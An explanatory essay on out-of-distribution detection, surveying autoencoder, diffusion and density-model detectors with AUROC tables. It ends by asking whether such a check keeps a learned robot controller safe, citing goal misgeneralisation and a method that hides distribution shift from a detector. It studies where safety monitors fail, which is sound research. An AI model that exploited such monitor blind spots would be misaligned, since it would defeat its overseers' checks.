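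In *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, Taylor Denouden and colleagues trained autoencoders on one digit at a time, treating the other nine as unfamiliar, and tried ten code sizes for each digit. For an autoencoder trained on 2s, the AUROC was 0.90 with a four-number code and 0.70 with a 64-number code. For one trained on 1s, it was at least 0.998 at every size, even when the code was as large as the image and the autoencoder could in principle have copied anything. A developer who has only familiar images can't run this comparison.

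The detector for 8s did much worse than the detector for 1s, with an AUROC of 0.778 at its best code size. This suggests that code size is not the only factor. An autoencoder trained on 8s or 2s has probably learned everything it needs to rebuild a 1, which is a single stroke, while one trained on 1s has never had to produce a loop.

### Unfamiliar inputs that are easier to rebuild

Yamaç and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on sharp, high-quality photographs and tested it on blurred ones. Its squared error was about a ninth as large on the most strongly blurred images as on sharp ones, and its AUROC for detecting blur was 0.133, far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Variational autoencoders tend to capture broad shapes better than fine detail, which blurring removes. On a robot, this detector would rate the view through a smeared lens as more familiar than the view through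 a clean one.

*DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) explains when such reversals happen in diffusion models. A detector can add noise to an image, let the model remove it, and use the difference between the result and the original as the reconstruction error. The best possible denoiser for a given kind of image returns the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one.

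Let *D*_F be the best denoiser for familiar images and *D*_U the best for unfamiliar ones. The detector has only *D*_F. If *x* is an unfamiliar image and *y* its noisy version, then

*x* − *D*_F(*y*) = [*x* − *D*_U(*y*)] + [*D*_U(*y*) − *D*_F(*y*)]

When both sides are squared and averaged, the cross term vanishes, because *D*_U(*y*) is the average of *x* given *y*. Subtracting the average error on familiar images gives the gap between the two kinds:

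gap = {E_U‖*x* − *D*_U(*y*)‖² − E_F‖*x* − *D*_F(*y*)‖²} + E_U‖*D*_U(*y*) − *D*_F(*y*)‖²

The part in curly brackets compares how hard the two kinds of image are to denoise, each with its own best denoiser. It is negative when the unfamiliar images are easier. The last term is the extra error from using the familiar images' denoiser on unfamiliar images, and it is never negative. Detection works on average only if the sum is positive. For example, suppose familiar images have an average error of 10, and unfamiliar ones would have an error of 4 with their own denoiser. If the mismatch adds 3, the detector gives the unfamiliar images an average score of 7 and rates them as more familiar than the familiar ones.

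Better training cannot remove the problem, because the result holds even for the best possible denoiser. Javid and colleagues also estimated both terms with trained models. Their familiar images came from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which contain tiny photographs of 10 and 100 kinds of object, and their unfamiliar images came from SVHN, which contains house numbers photographed from the street. The house numbers were so much easier to denoise that the mismatch term made up only 18% to 51% of the difference. The formula for denoisers does not strictly cover ordinary autoencoders, but the digits and the blurred photographs follow the same pattern.

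Unfamiliar inputs can also score too low without being simpler in any ordinary sense. Javid and colleagues picture familiar data on two parallel sheets, with unfamiliar data on a third sheet midway between them. If the familiar sheets are at heights +1 and −1, the unfamiliar one is at 0. When the noise is large compared with the distance between the sheets, the denoiser cannot determine which familiar sheet an input came from, so it returns a height near 0. That is nearly correct for the unfamiliar inputs but wrong by about 1 for the familiar ones.

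With noise of standard deviation 3, the average squared error in height is about 0.90 for familiar inputs and 0.09 for unfamiliar ones. With noise of 0.3, the denoiser usually identifies the nearest sheet and returns its height. The errors are about 0.001 for familiar inputs and 0.77 for unfamiliar ones, so the detector works. A developer has to choose the noise level without knowing where the unfamiliar data will lie.

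### Measuring sensitivity as well as error

The two-sheet model also suggests a remedy, which is to measure how much the denoiser's output changes when the noisy input changes slightly. Near the midpoint between the sheets, a small change to the input makes one familiar sheet much more probable than the other, so the output changes sharply. It changes less when the input is near either sheet. Javid and colleagues prove that in this model, uncertainty about which sheet an input came from is higher on average for unfamiliar inputs at every noise level, including those where unfamiliar inputs have lower reconstruction error than familiar ones.

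Their detector, DUO, combines the two signals. It computes the reconstruction error, then nudges the noisy image in 32 random directions and measures how strongly one of the network's intermediate layers responds. It chooses the layer and the weighting by using rotated and flipped copies of familiar images as stand-ins for unfamiliar ones. The proof covers an idealised denoiser, so experiments are needed to test whether a real network's intermediate layers carry the signal.

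The researchers tested DUO on 12 pairs of image collections. The fourth collection, CelebA, contains celebrity faces. The table compares DUO's AUROC with those of its reconstruction part alone and two earlier diffusion-based detectors, DDPM-OOD and EigenScore. DDPM-OOD relies on reconstruction error, and EigenScore measures the variation among clean images consistent with a noisy one.

| Familiar | Unfamiliar | DUO, reconstruction only | DDPM-OOD | EigenScore | DUO |
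|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.996 | 0.922 | 0.965 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-100 | 0.993 | 0.928 | 0.944 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.558 | 0.992 | 0.888 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.601 | 0.618 | 0.880 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.148 | 0.944 | 0.810 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.827 | 0.642 | 0.873 | 0.872 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.524 | 0.462 | 0.642 | 0.657 |
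| CIFAR-100 | CelebA | 0.697 | 0.496 | 0.427 | 0.544 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.122 | 0.870 | 0.661 | 0.839 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.993 | 0.963 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.994 | 0.972 | 0.982 | 0.994 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| Average | | 0.704 | 0.817 | 0.838 | 0.897 |

Reconstruction error does very well when the familiar images are house numbers, which are simple, and the unfamiliar ones are more complex. When the roles are reversed, the reconstruction part of DUO scores only 0.148 and 0.122 on two dataset pairs. DDPM-OOD scores 0.944 and 0.870 on the same pairs, so results depend heavily on how a detector adds noise and measures the error. But with CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, DDPM-OOD does slightly worse than guessing on both CIFAR-10 and CelebA.

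DUO also does poorly on those two pairs. It scores a weak 0.657 on CIFAR-10 and 0.544 on CelebA, which is close to guessing given that each test used only 500 familiar and 500 unfamiliar images. CIFAR-10 is hard for any detector because its photographs resemble those in CIFAR-100. The low score on CelebA's faces is more surprising, although CIFAR-100 does include some pictures of people.

The network does seem to contain the signal needed to separate the faces. When Javid and colleagues used other CelebA images to choose DUO's layer and noise levels, its AUROC on that pair rose from 0.544 to 0.769. On CIFAR-10 it fell slightly, from 0.657 to 0.645, so the examples helped DUO detect only the kind of unfamiliar input they came from.

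In other tests, DUO scored 0.999 at telling human faces from animal faces in higher-resolution images, and 0.813 at telling close-up textures from a broad collection of everyday photographs. It also needs a diffusion model trained on the familiar data. On a data-centre graphics chip, it takes 0.28 seconds per small image, compared with 9.48 for EigenScore and 3.62 for DDPM-OOD. A camera recording ten frames a second would produce nearly three frames in the time DUO takes to check one.

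### Other repairs

**Distance in latent space.** The short code of (1000,1000) is far from the training codes, and in 2018 Denouden and colleagues proposed adding this distance to the score. They used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how many standard deviations a code lies from the average training code, adjusted for correlations between the code's numbers. For (1000,1000) it is almost 1,000, so the detector would raise an alarm.

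On MNIST, with the code size that worked best for reconstruction error, the combined score had a higher AUROC than reconstruction error alone for eight of the ten digits. AUROC rose from 0.861 to 0.912 for 3s but fell from 0.920 to 0.802 for 5s.

The repair does not help detect inputs between clusters and may make them harder to detect. If the training codes run from 1 to 3 and from 11 to 13, the average code is 7. The input (7,7) then has zero distance from the average as well as zero reconstruction error. Denouden and colleagues used a single digit as the familiar class in each experiment and left the case of several classes to future work. Using a separate average for each cluster would catch (7,7), but not an unfamiliar input whose code falls inside a cluster and which the decoder rebuilds well.

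Yamaç and colleagues add slightly damaged versions of familiar inputs to the training data. They train the autoencoder to turn each one back into the clean original, and they directly discourage it from copying its input by penalising output that is too close to the damaged version.

For photographs with noise, blur, rain or underwater distortion, the average AUROC rose from 0.504 to 0.929. The training damage included artificial blur and noise but no rain or water, so the benefit extended to some kinds of damage absent from training. The gain was much smaller for unfamiliar objects. On the digits 4, 5 and 7, the AUROC rose from 0.893 to 0.897, or to 0.929 with several further changes. With each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes as the familiar one in turn, the best version averaged only 0.717, even though the researchers used some unfamiliar images to choose which version of each network to keep.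 Their mathematical guarantee covers only inputs close to the damaged copies used in training.

**Rebuilding features instead of pixels.** Zhou (2022) points out in *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* that an autoencoder with no constant terms turns an all-black image into itself, so it rebuilds that image perfectly whatever its training data were. Zhou instead runs each image through a trained classifier and has the autoencoder rebuild the numbers in the classifier's second-to-last layer, which describe the content of the image and omit most of its detail.

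Rebuilding features instead of images can by itself make detection much worse. With CIFAR-100 as familiar and cropped pictures of scenes as unfamiliar, an earlier detector that rebuilt images had an AUROC of 0.700. Rebuilding features lowered it to 0.075. Classifiers tend to produce smaller feature values for unfamiliar images, which leaves less room for reconstruction error. When Zhou divided each error by the overall size of the features, the AUROC rose to 0.981, and further refinements raised it to 0.990.

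The method depends on the quality of its classifier, which needs labelled training data and must be very confident on familiar images. To increase that confidence, Zhou left out a standard training penalty, which cut the accuracy of one of the two classifiers on CIFAR-100 from 77% to 72%. That classifier also gave the weaker detection results. Because the features describe what distinguishes the known classes, the detector may miss a change in something the classifier has learned to ignore, such as an open door in the background of a robot's view.

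**Normalised autoencoders.** Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, tackle the basic problem that training puts no constraint on the error away from the data. They convert the reconstruction error *E*(*x*) into a probability density:

*p*(*x*) = exp(−*E*(*x*)) / Ω

The constant Ω makes the total probability one, so the autoencoder can no longer have a low error everywhere. Computing Ω directly is impractical, but training doesn't require it. Instead, training draws samples from *p* by starting at some input and repeatedly stepping in the direction that lowers the error, with some random noise. These samples collect wherever the autoencoder rebuilds inputs well. Training then lowers the error on real data and raises it on the samples. In the diagonal example, samples would move past (3,3), and a flexible enough network would learn to rebuild those points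 badly.

When the CMS Collaboration tried this on its jets, training failed because both errors eventually grew uncontrollably. Training minimises the average error on real data minus the average error on the samples, and this difference can fall without limit if the error on the samples keeps growing. A modified formula prevented this, and the AUROC rose for about 4,000 passes through the data before it began to fall. The region of low error had spread to include unfamiliar jets, but the two average errors still matched, so the training figures did not show the change.

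The collaboration solved this by comparing the positions of the samples and the real data instead of their errors. It trained the network to minimise the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the samples would have to move to match the real data. Training became stable, and the AUROC peaked where this distance was smallest, so a developer could choose when to stop training without any unfamiliar examples. The comparison took about 90% of the computing time and could make training up to ten times slower, but the finished detector runs as fast as an ordinary autoencoder.

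This repair is the most thorough, and it worked on the same jets where plain autoencoders had failed at every code size. But each jet had only eight measurements, while a 640-by-480-pixel colour camera frame has more than 900,000. During training, the sampling procedure would have to search that far larger space for regions the autoencoder rebuilds well. The repair also turns the autoencoder into a density model, which can still give some unfamiliar inputs higher likelihoods than familiar ones.

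## Why do density models rate some unfamiliar inputs as more likely than familiar ones?

According to *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, 2020), Christopher Bishop proposed in 1994 using a density model to detect unfamiliar inputs, with an alarm whenever an input's likelihood fell below a threshold. Bishop's test worked on lists of 16 features. When density models became good enough to handle whole images, many researchers expected the same test to work on those too.

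*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reports that Glow, a normalising flow for images, can give unfamiliar images higher likelihoods, and therefore shorter codes, than familiar ones. After training on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, the model gave new CIFAR-10 photographs an average code length of 3.464 bits for each of the 3,072 values in an image, compared with 2.389 bits for SVHN images of house numbers. That is about 10,600 bits for a whole CIFAR-10 photograph and 7,300 for an SVHN image.

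A likelihood threshold therefore does far worse than guessing on this pair of datasets. Morningstar and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.064 for Glow, meaning that Glow assigned a higher likelihood to the house-number image than to the familiar photograph in about 94% of comparisons.

Nalisnick and colleagues ruled out several simple causes. The whole range of likelihoods was higher for house numbers, so a few odd images could not explain the result. The effect appeared throughout training, and averaging five separately trained models did not remove it. Variational autoencoders and PixelCNN, which predicts an image's pixels one after another, had the same problem. Models trained on pictures of clothing also gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits, and Glow trained on celebrity faces gave higher likelihoods to house numbers. But a model trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihoods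 to CIFAR-10. Images of a single colour received the highest likelihoods.

Reversing the test would not help, because images of random noise have much lower likelihoods than familiar photographs. Unfamiliar images can have likelihoods above or below the range for familiar ones.

### Low-entropy inputs have short codes

Even a perfect model can rate unfamiliar inputs as more likely than familiar ones, as the four-symbol sensor from the explanation of code length shows. A working sensor's readings take 1.75 bits each on average. If the sensor breaks and reports only A, each reading takes one bit, so a detector based on code length rates the broken sensor's readings as more familiar than the working sensor's.

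In general, if a code fits the familiar distribution *P* perfectly, inputs from another distribution *Q* have an average code length of

*H*(*Q*) + KL(*Q* ‖ *P*)

The first term is the entropy of the unfamiliar inputs, and the second is the extra cost of the mismatch. Familiar inputs average *H*(*P*) bits. Unfamiliar inputs therefore have shorter codes on average when

*H*(*P*) − *H*(*Q*) > KL(*Q* ‖ *P*)

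For the broken sensor, the entropy falls by 1.75 bits and the mismatch adds only 1.

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues found the same pattern across 12 image collections in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (2019). They trained models on CIFAR-10 and compared each image's likelihood with its size after ordinary lossless compression. The correlation was stronger than −0.9, so compressed size alone would have ranked the images in almost the same order as the trained model did.

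They also ran a controlled test in which they averaged the pixels of random-noise images in larger and larger blocks until each image was a single colour. The likelihood rose at every step, although none of these images resembled the training data.

Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect to variance. Photographs of house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around them. For flows that stretch space by the same factor everywhere, they derived an approximate formula in which this smaller variance raises the average likelihood whatever the model's parameters. When they moved the pixel values of both kinds of image towards mid-grey, the model rated both as more likely.

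Fog and blur also remove variation from images. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) trained a newer kind of flow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on artificially damaged photographs. A likelihood threshold had an AUROC of 0.33 for fog, 0.20 for blur and 0.19 for reduced contrast. A vehicle with this detector would tend to rate a foggy view as more familiar than a clear one.

### The densest region may contain no samples

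A model can give an image a high likelihood and yet never generate anything like it, because likelihood is a density, and a region's probability also depends on its volume. In high dimensions, volume can matter far more than density.

A flow for these images usually maps its data to a standard bell curve in 3,072 dimensions. At distance *r* from the origin, the log-density is −*r*²/2 plus a constant, so the density is highest at the origin. But *r*² is the sum of 3,072 squared numbers that average 1 each, so samples lie about √3,072, or 55.4, from the origin, and nearly all are between 53 and 58. The log-density at the origin is 3,072/2 = 1,536 nats (units of the natural logarithm), or 2,216 bits, higher than at a typical sample.

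Even so, samples almost never fall near the origin because that region has so little volume. Halving the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions divides its volume by 2^3,072. The density at half the typical distance is only about 2^1,662 times higher, which is far too little to make up for the lost volume.

Four of the researchers behind the 2018 finding proposed a typicality test in 2019. Instead of asking whether an input's likelihood is high, it asks whether the likelihood is close to the usual value. It raises an alarm when

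|−log *p*(*x*) − *H*| > *ε*

where *H* is the average of −log *p*(*x*) over the training data and *ε* is a threshold. In the bell-curve example, this quantity has a standard deviation of about 39 nats across samples, so the origin, which is 1,536 nats away from the average, sets off the alarm easily. The original test was for batches of inputs. When Morningstar and colleagues applied it to single images, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 and house numbers rose from 0.064 to 0.870.

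The test still reduces an input to one number, so it can miss unfamiliar inputs. A point whose 3,072 coordinates all equal 1 is √3,072 from the origin, so it has a typical density, although it looks nothing like random noise. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that any score computed from a single input does no better than guessing on some unfamiliar distributions, even with a perfect model of the familiar data.

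These blind spots appeared in experiments by Bomatter and colleagues, where the typicality test had an AUROC of 0.421 when CIFAR-10 was familiar and celebrity faces were unfamiliar. The likelihoods of the two datasets overlapped, and the faces' likelihoods were more tightly clustered, so the faces often looked more typical than the familiar photographs. The test also flagged most strongly the CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds, which are familiar but have unusually high likelihoods.

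Zhang and colleagues also question the reasoning behind the test. Suppose a coin lands heads 75% of the time. In 100 tosses, the most probable sequence is all heads, with a code length of 41.5 bits. Any particular sequence with 75 heads is far less probable, with a code length of 81 bits. They see no principled reason to call the all-heads sequence unfamiliar while accepting a less probable one. The atypicality test of Høst-Madsen and colleagues does provide a reason, because a second code can describe the all-heads sequence in fewer bits.

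### Correcting for complexity

Serrà and colleagues use a general-purpose image compressor as the second code. Their score is

*S*(*x*) = −log₂ *p*(*x*) − *L*(*x*)

where *L*(*x*) is the compressed size in bits, and a higher score means a less familiar input. Suppose a CIFAR-10 photograph takes 10,600 bits with the trained model and 14,000 with the compressor, while a house number takes 7,300 and 9,000. Their scores are −3,400 and −1,700, so the house number now looks less familiar. The trained model gives it a shorter code, but so does a compressor that knows nothing about CIFAR-10.

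With Glow, the correction raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950. For the similar photographs in CIFAR-100, it rose less, from 0.582 to 0.736. Even this figure is probably too high. Serrà and colleagues compared unfamiliar images with the model's own training images, and by that measure new CIFAR-10 photographs also scored 0.618. Some of the apparent detection therefore came from the difference between training images and new ones.

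The correction can also make detection much worse. Bomatter and colleagues tried it with the PNG format and a model trained on celebrity faces. The AUROC fell from 0.728 to 0.224 for CIFAR-10 photographs, and from an already poor 0.179 to 0.077 for house numbers. The score is the difference between two code lengths, so it can depend on how well PNG suits a kind of image as well as on how unfamiliar the image is.

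### Is the trained model at fault?

Zhang and colleagues argue that the likelihood test is sound and that the models are wrong. They say that collecting more photographs in the way that produced CIFAR-10 would never yield an image of a house number. If so, the true density of house-number images is zero, and a perfect model would detect every one. In the formula above, KL(*Q* ‖ *P*) would be infinite, so no difference in entropy could outweigh it.

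A very small error could cause the inversion. In the earlier example, a model could shift 1% of its probability to an unfamiliar image with almost no effect on its training loss. If there are a million equally probable familiar images, spreading that 1% evenly over 10,000 unfamiliar ones makes each of them slightly more likely than any familiar image. With 100 unfamiliar images, about 0.01% would be enough.

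This account fits the fact that images of house numbers are simple. There are many more ways to fill an image with varied texture than with smooth areas, so smooth images may occupy a much smaller part of the space. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea using the number of directions in which data can vary.

In one example, familiar data is spread over a thin sheet and unfamiliar data along a thin thread. Both have a width of 1 in their long directions and a thickness of 0.00001 in the others. The thread is thin in one more direction than the sheet, so the same probability gives it a density 100,000 times as high. If the model gives the thread one ten-thousandth of the probability, the density at the thread's centre is about ten times that at the sheet's centre, but only one sample in 10,000 comes from the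 thread.

This also explains why the inversion happens only one way. A model could give a high density to unfamiliar data that vary in more directions than the familiar data only by assigning them a large share of the probability, and it would then often generate them. Kamkari and colleagues therefore accept an input as familiar only if its likelihood is high and the density around it spreads out in enough directions.

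The thread example does not explain why a model trained on animals and vehicles would give house numbers any extra density. Kamkari and colleagues point to work from 2020 by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues, and by Robin Schirrmeister and colleagues, which found that flows for images mainly learn local patterns, such as how one pixel relates to its neighbours. Many kinds of image share these patterns, so a flow that predicts them well in images of animals and vehicles also predicts them well in images of house numbers.

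Upside-down photographs are a simple example, because they keep most of the relationships between neighbouring pixels. Morningstar and colleagues found that likelihood under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 detected upside-down CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of 0.505, which is no better than guessing.

The network's design contributes to this. Zhang and colleagues report that Schirrmeister's group replaced Glow's convolutional layers, which process small neighbourhoods of pixels, with layers that connect every pixel to every other. Detection improved on the difficult pairs, although the likelihood of familiar images got worse. Zhang and colleagues also trained a model to give particular unfamiliar images low likelihoods and found that familiar images could keep high ones. Such a model can therefore represent likelihoods that separate the two groups, but ordinary training does not produce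 them, and this remedy requires examples of the images to reject.

### Density depends on the choice of coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that better training would not be enough to fix the problem. A density's value depends on the units of measurement, so stretching the measurement scale more in some places than in others can change which inputs look most likely.

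Suppose a robot measures its distance *x* from the nearest wall. In training, *x* ranges from 1 to 10 metres with a density proportional to 1/*x*. A distance of 1 metre has ten times the density of 10 metres, so a detector would rate 10 metres as less familiar. Some cameras instead record a quantity proportional to 1/*x*. In that coordinate, the density is proportional to *x*, and 10 metres has ten times the density of 1 metre. If the robot records the logarithm of the distance, every value has the same density.

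All three versions contain the same information, and the density model is perfect in each. Yet they give opposite answers about which wall is less familiar, or no answer. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, a suitable change of coordinates can produce any ranking of the points. The typicality test has the same weakness, because every point is perfectly typical in coordinates where the density is uniform.

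Counting bits does not avoid the problem, because steps that are equal in metres are unequal in 1/*x*. Le Lan and Dinh illustrate the problem with an image in which nearly all pixels are shades of black and about one in a thousand is white. The black pixels are spread over a thousand times as much colour space as the white ones, so both have the same density. A rare dark grey has a tenth of that density. A perfect density model would therefore flag the dark grey, which people can hardly tell from black, and accept the white pixels, which clearly stand out.

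The ratio of two densities does not depend on the choice of coordinates, because changing coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. But the developer has to choose the second density, such as Serrà's compressor, and that choice amounts to a guess about what unfamiliar inputs will look like.

### Which explanations are compatible?

Most of these explanations fit together. The results on simple images, low variance and typicality all concern the low entropy of the unfamiliar inputs. Local pixel patterns help explain why the mismatch penalty is too small to outweigh the effect of this low entropy. Kamkari and colleagues explain how a model can rate house numbers as more likely than familiar images without generating house numbers. They describe their account as complementary to Kirichenko's, and it also agrees with Zhang's view that a trained model can be badly wrong in a region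 of tiny volume.

Researchers disagree mainly about what a perfect density model would do. Zhang and colleagues point out that a change of coordinates cannot give a positive density to an input whose density is zero. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight random noise in the images would make every density positive. Zhang and colleagues concede that their assumption about CIFAR-10 and house numbers cannot be tested.

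Even a perfect model fails on the broken sensor, because the reading A occurs in ordinary use. It is less clear whether a perfect model would also fail on house numbers, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Resultant*, call the ultimate cause of the paradox unresolved. A developer with an imperfect model faces both problems, and cannot tell from the model's likelihoods on familiar data how badly it will rank unfamiliar inputs.

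### How current detectors compare

Several detectors now use more than the likelihood. DoSE, by Morningstar and colleagues, checks whether several statistics have their usual values. For a flow, these are the likelihood and its two components (the density of the transformed input and the amount of stretching). If one component is unusually high and the other unusually low, the likelihood can still be ordinary, but DoSE can detect the unusual components.

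Bomatter and colleagues' method, Signal in the Noise (SITN), uses a flow to turn an image into 3,072 numbers. For a familiar image, these should look like independent draws from a bell curve. One statistic tests whether the numbers have the right spread and shape, and another tests whether they contain regular patterns. If every number equals 1, they pass the typicality test but fail both of these.

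The table gives the AUROCs that Bomatter and colleagues measured using the same kind of flow for every method.

| Familiar | Unfamiliar | Likelihood | Typicality | Complexity correction | DoSE | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.782 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.615 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.729 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
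| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.884 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.224 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.077 | 0.776 | 0.986 |

SITN is the only method that stays well above 0.5 on every pair, but its 0.671 for celebrity faces against CIFAR-10 would protect a machine poorly. It also wrongly flags some familiar photographs with large plain backgrounds, because the flow does not turn those areas into proper noise. On damaged photographs it averaged 0.85, against 0.59 for likelihood, but only 0.64 for fog.

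The complexity correction does much worse than plain likelihood when the familiar images are house numbers. Li and colleagues had warned about this pattern in 2024. Researchers tend to design new scores for the pairs of familiar and unfamiliar data on which likelihood fails, and many of those scores lose accuracy on pairs where likelihood already worked. A developer who does not know which inputs the system will receive cannot choose the right score for each case.

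Published figures also depend on details of the test. Morningstar and colleagues reported an AUROC of at least 0.976 for DoSE on celebrity faces against CIFAR-10, while the table gives 0.432. The two teams used different flows, and how they resized the images may also have mattered. Bomatter and colleagues cite another detector whose AUROC on this pair fell from 0.999 to 0.502 when its developers shrank the faces instead of enlarging the CIFAR-10 photographs. Enlarging photographs blurs them, and a detector can respond to the blur instead of the difference in content.

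The inversion also occurs in data other than images. Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, trained a flow on two-second recordings of electrical activity in the brain. Each recording contains 3,800 numbers, slightly more than a CIFAR-10 image. They filtered out the fast fluctuations, as a wrongly configured device might. The more they removed, the higher the likelihood the flow gave the recordings, and the AUROC of likelihood fell from 0.461 to 0.246 and then to 0.016. The AUROC of typicality rose to 0.975 with the strongest filter but was close to chance with the weakest, where SITN scored 0.822.

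Bomatter and Gouk also measured whether detection helped a classifier that labels recordings as normal or abnormal. Its accuracy was 80.5% on ordinary recordings and 67.5% when half of the recordings came from a simulated device with the wrong sampling rate. When SITN rejected the recordings it flagged, accuracy on the rest rose to 80.7%, but the classifier then labelled only about half of the recordings.

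### Compact states instead of pixels

Likelihood does much better on tables of measurements than on images. Kim and colleagues tested a simple flow with a likelihood threshold on all 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, a standard collection for anomaly detection. Its mean AUROC was 0.8575, the highest of 14 methods, and the runner-up scored 0.8363. Its AUROC was below 0.5, the level of random guessing, on only one dataset, where it scored 0.465 and most of the other methods were also below 0.5. Likelihood also beat the typicality test overall, so a remedy for images can make detection worse on other kinds of data.

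The average includes some weak results, with AUROCs below 0.6 on five datasets. Kim and colleagues also chose each method's settings to maximise its average AUROC on these same datasets. This treats the methods alike, but a developer without labelled anomalies could not choose settings this way and should expect somewhat worse results.

They attribute the difference between tables and images partly to dimension. Most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. Their theorem shows that when the entropy difference outweighs the mismatch, the possible size of the inversion grows in proportion to the number of dimensions.

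Suppose the familiar data follow a standard bell curve in every direction and the unfamiliar data have the same centre but 10% less spread. With a perfect model, the likelihood test has an AUROC of about 0.43 in 3 dimensions, 0.28 in 30, 0.03 in 300 and practically zero in 3,072. Each direction makes the unfamiliar data look only slightly more likely, but as the number of dimensions increases, the total difference grows faster than the random variation.

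Kim and colleagues found a similar trend when they reduced images to fewer statistically independent components. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set and house numbers as the unfamiliar one, the AUROC rose from 0.084 with 1,024 components to 0.349 with 30, which is still worse than guessing. When they swapped the two sets, the same reduction lowered the AUROC from 0.993 to 0.862, so discarding components also removed useful information.

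The other cause they suggest is correlation. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so the numbers in an image vary together, whereas the columns of a table may record different things. By one estimate, CIFAR-10 images vary in only about 11 independent ways, or 0.4% of their 3,072 dimensions. For four of the tabular datasets, the share was 39% to 81%. The explanation is plausible, but images and tables differ in many other ways, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of correlation.

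These results are a reason to run the detector on a compact description of the machine's state where possible. A robot's joint angles, speeds, motor temperatures and distances to nearby objects might come to 30 numbers, while a colour camera frame has more than 900,000. The shorter description is closer to the data on which likelihood works well, and an engineer can also consider what each number means and which units suit it.

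However, a change is only detectable in a compact state if it affects that state. The factory robot's joint angles may be ordinary when it opens the emergency exit. A middle course is to use embeddings, which are lists of features that a neural network extracts from an image or text, but these may also omit whatever has changed, as the classifier features in Zhou's detector may. On ten datasets of embeddings, Kim and colleagues found AUROCs ranging from 0.501 for film reviews to 0.953 for CIFAR-10, so the result depends heavily on what the features preserve.

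Low dimension also does not protect against the broken sensor, which fooled a perfect model one reading at a time. A temperature sensor stuck at its most common value would make every frame look slightly more familiar than usual. An alarm that goes off when a reading stays exactly the same for too long would catch that fault without a density model.

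## If an input passes the check, will the system behave as it did in testing?

Suppose the detector flags every input its designers wanted it to catch. The learned controller then acts only on inputs that compress well. Monroe's argument for an "in distribution detector" implies that the controller's failure rate on those inputs will match the rate engineers measured in testing.

The system will fail at about the tested rate if the accepted inputs have the same distribution as the tested ones, or nearly the same. If no kind of accepted input is more than *k* times as common in deployment as in testing, the failure rate is at most *k* times the tested rate. With *k* = 3, a tested rate of 3 in 10,000 could rise to 9 in 10,000. However, a check applied to one input at a time does not limit *k*. The wet-road frames were forty times as common in the rainier city as in training, and all of them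 could pass the check.

*Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) argues that if an observer cannot discern any shift in a sequence of data, then from that observer's viewpoint, performing well out of distribution is the same as performing well in distribution. The paper applies this idea to training by learning descriptions of the data in which a shift detector finds no change. How useful the idea is for a safety check depends on how well the observer detects shifts. A compressor that scores one frame at a time is a weak observer, and a change too small to affect its score may still alter what the controller does.

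### Inputs that compress well but need new behaviour

A critic in *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution* objected to the forum proposal on this point. The critic argued that people want the check because a learned system's abilities may carry over to situations outside its training, but an autoencoder is also a learned system, so it may compress some unfamiliar inputs well. In the experiments with handwritten digits, autoencoders rebuilt 1s they had never trained on, which supports the critic's claim about autoencoders.

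The critic's example is set in the factory where the proposal's Atlas robot works. A new machine with some AI features arrives. The robot never trained alongside other AI systems, so the situation is out-of-distribution and could cause goal misgeneralisation. Yet the machine might look and move enough like the old equipment for frames showing it to compress well.

For instance, the robot may have learned to reach into a press whenever it is open, because the old presses ran on a fixed cycle. If the new press changes its cycle in response to the robot's arm, reaching in may be dangerous. Each frame still shows an ordinary open press, so the detector doesn't flag it.

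The critic therefore asked whether the training examples are "enough to fully train the correct behaviors for what's compressible". A small latent space might make them enough. If the short code has 10 bits, there are 1,024 possible codes, so a million training frames provide almost a thousand examples per code on average. If the examples cover the codes fairly evenly, the robot has practised with every code an accepted frame could have.

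The critic anticipated this answer and rejected it. Good coverage helps only if the code groups situations as people would, and an input may compress well to a code that stands for something else. A worker in grey overalls kneeling on the floor might get the code for a pile of grey sacks. If the rebuilt image is close enough to the original in pixel values, the detector raises no alarm. The robot has had plenty of practice with sacks and has learned to push them aside, so it might do the same to the worker.

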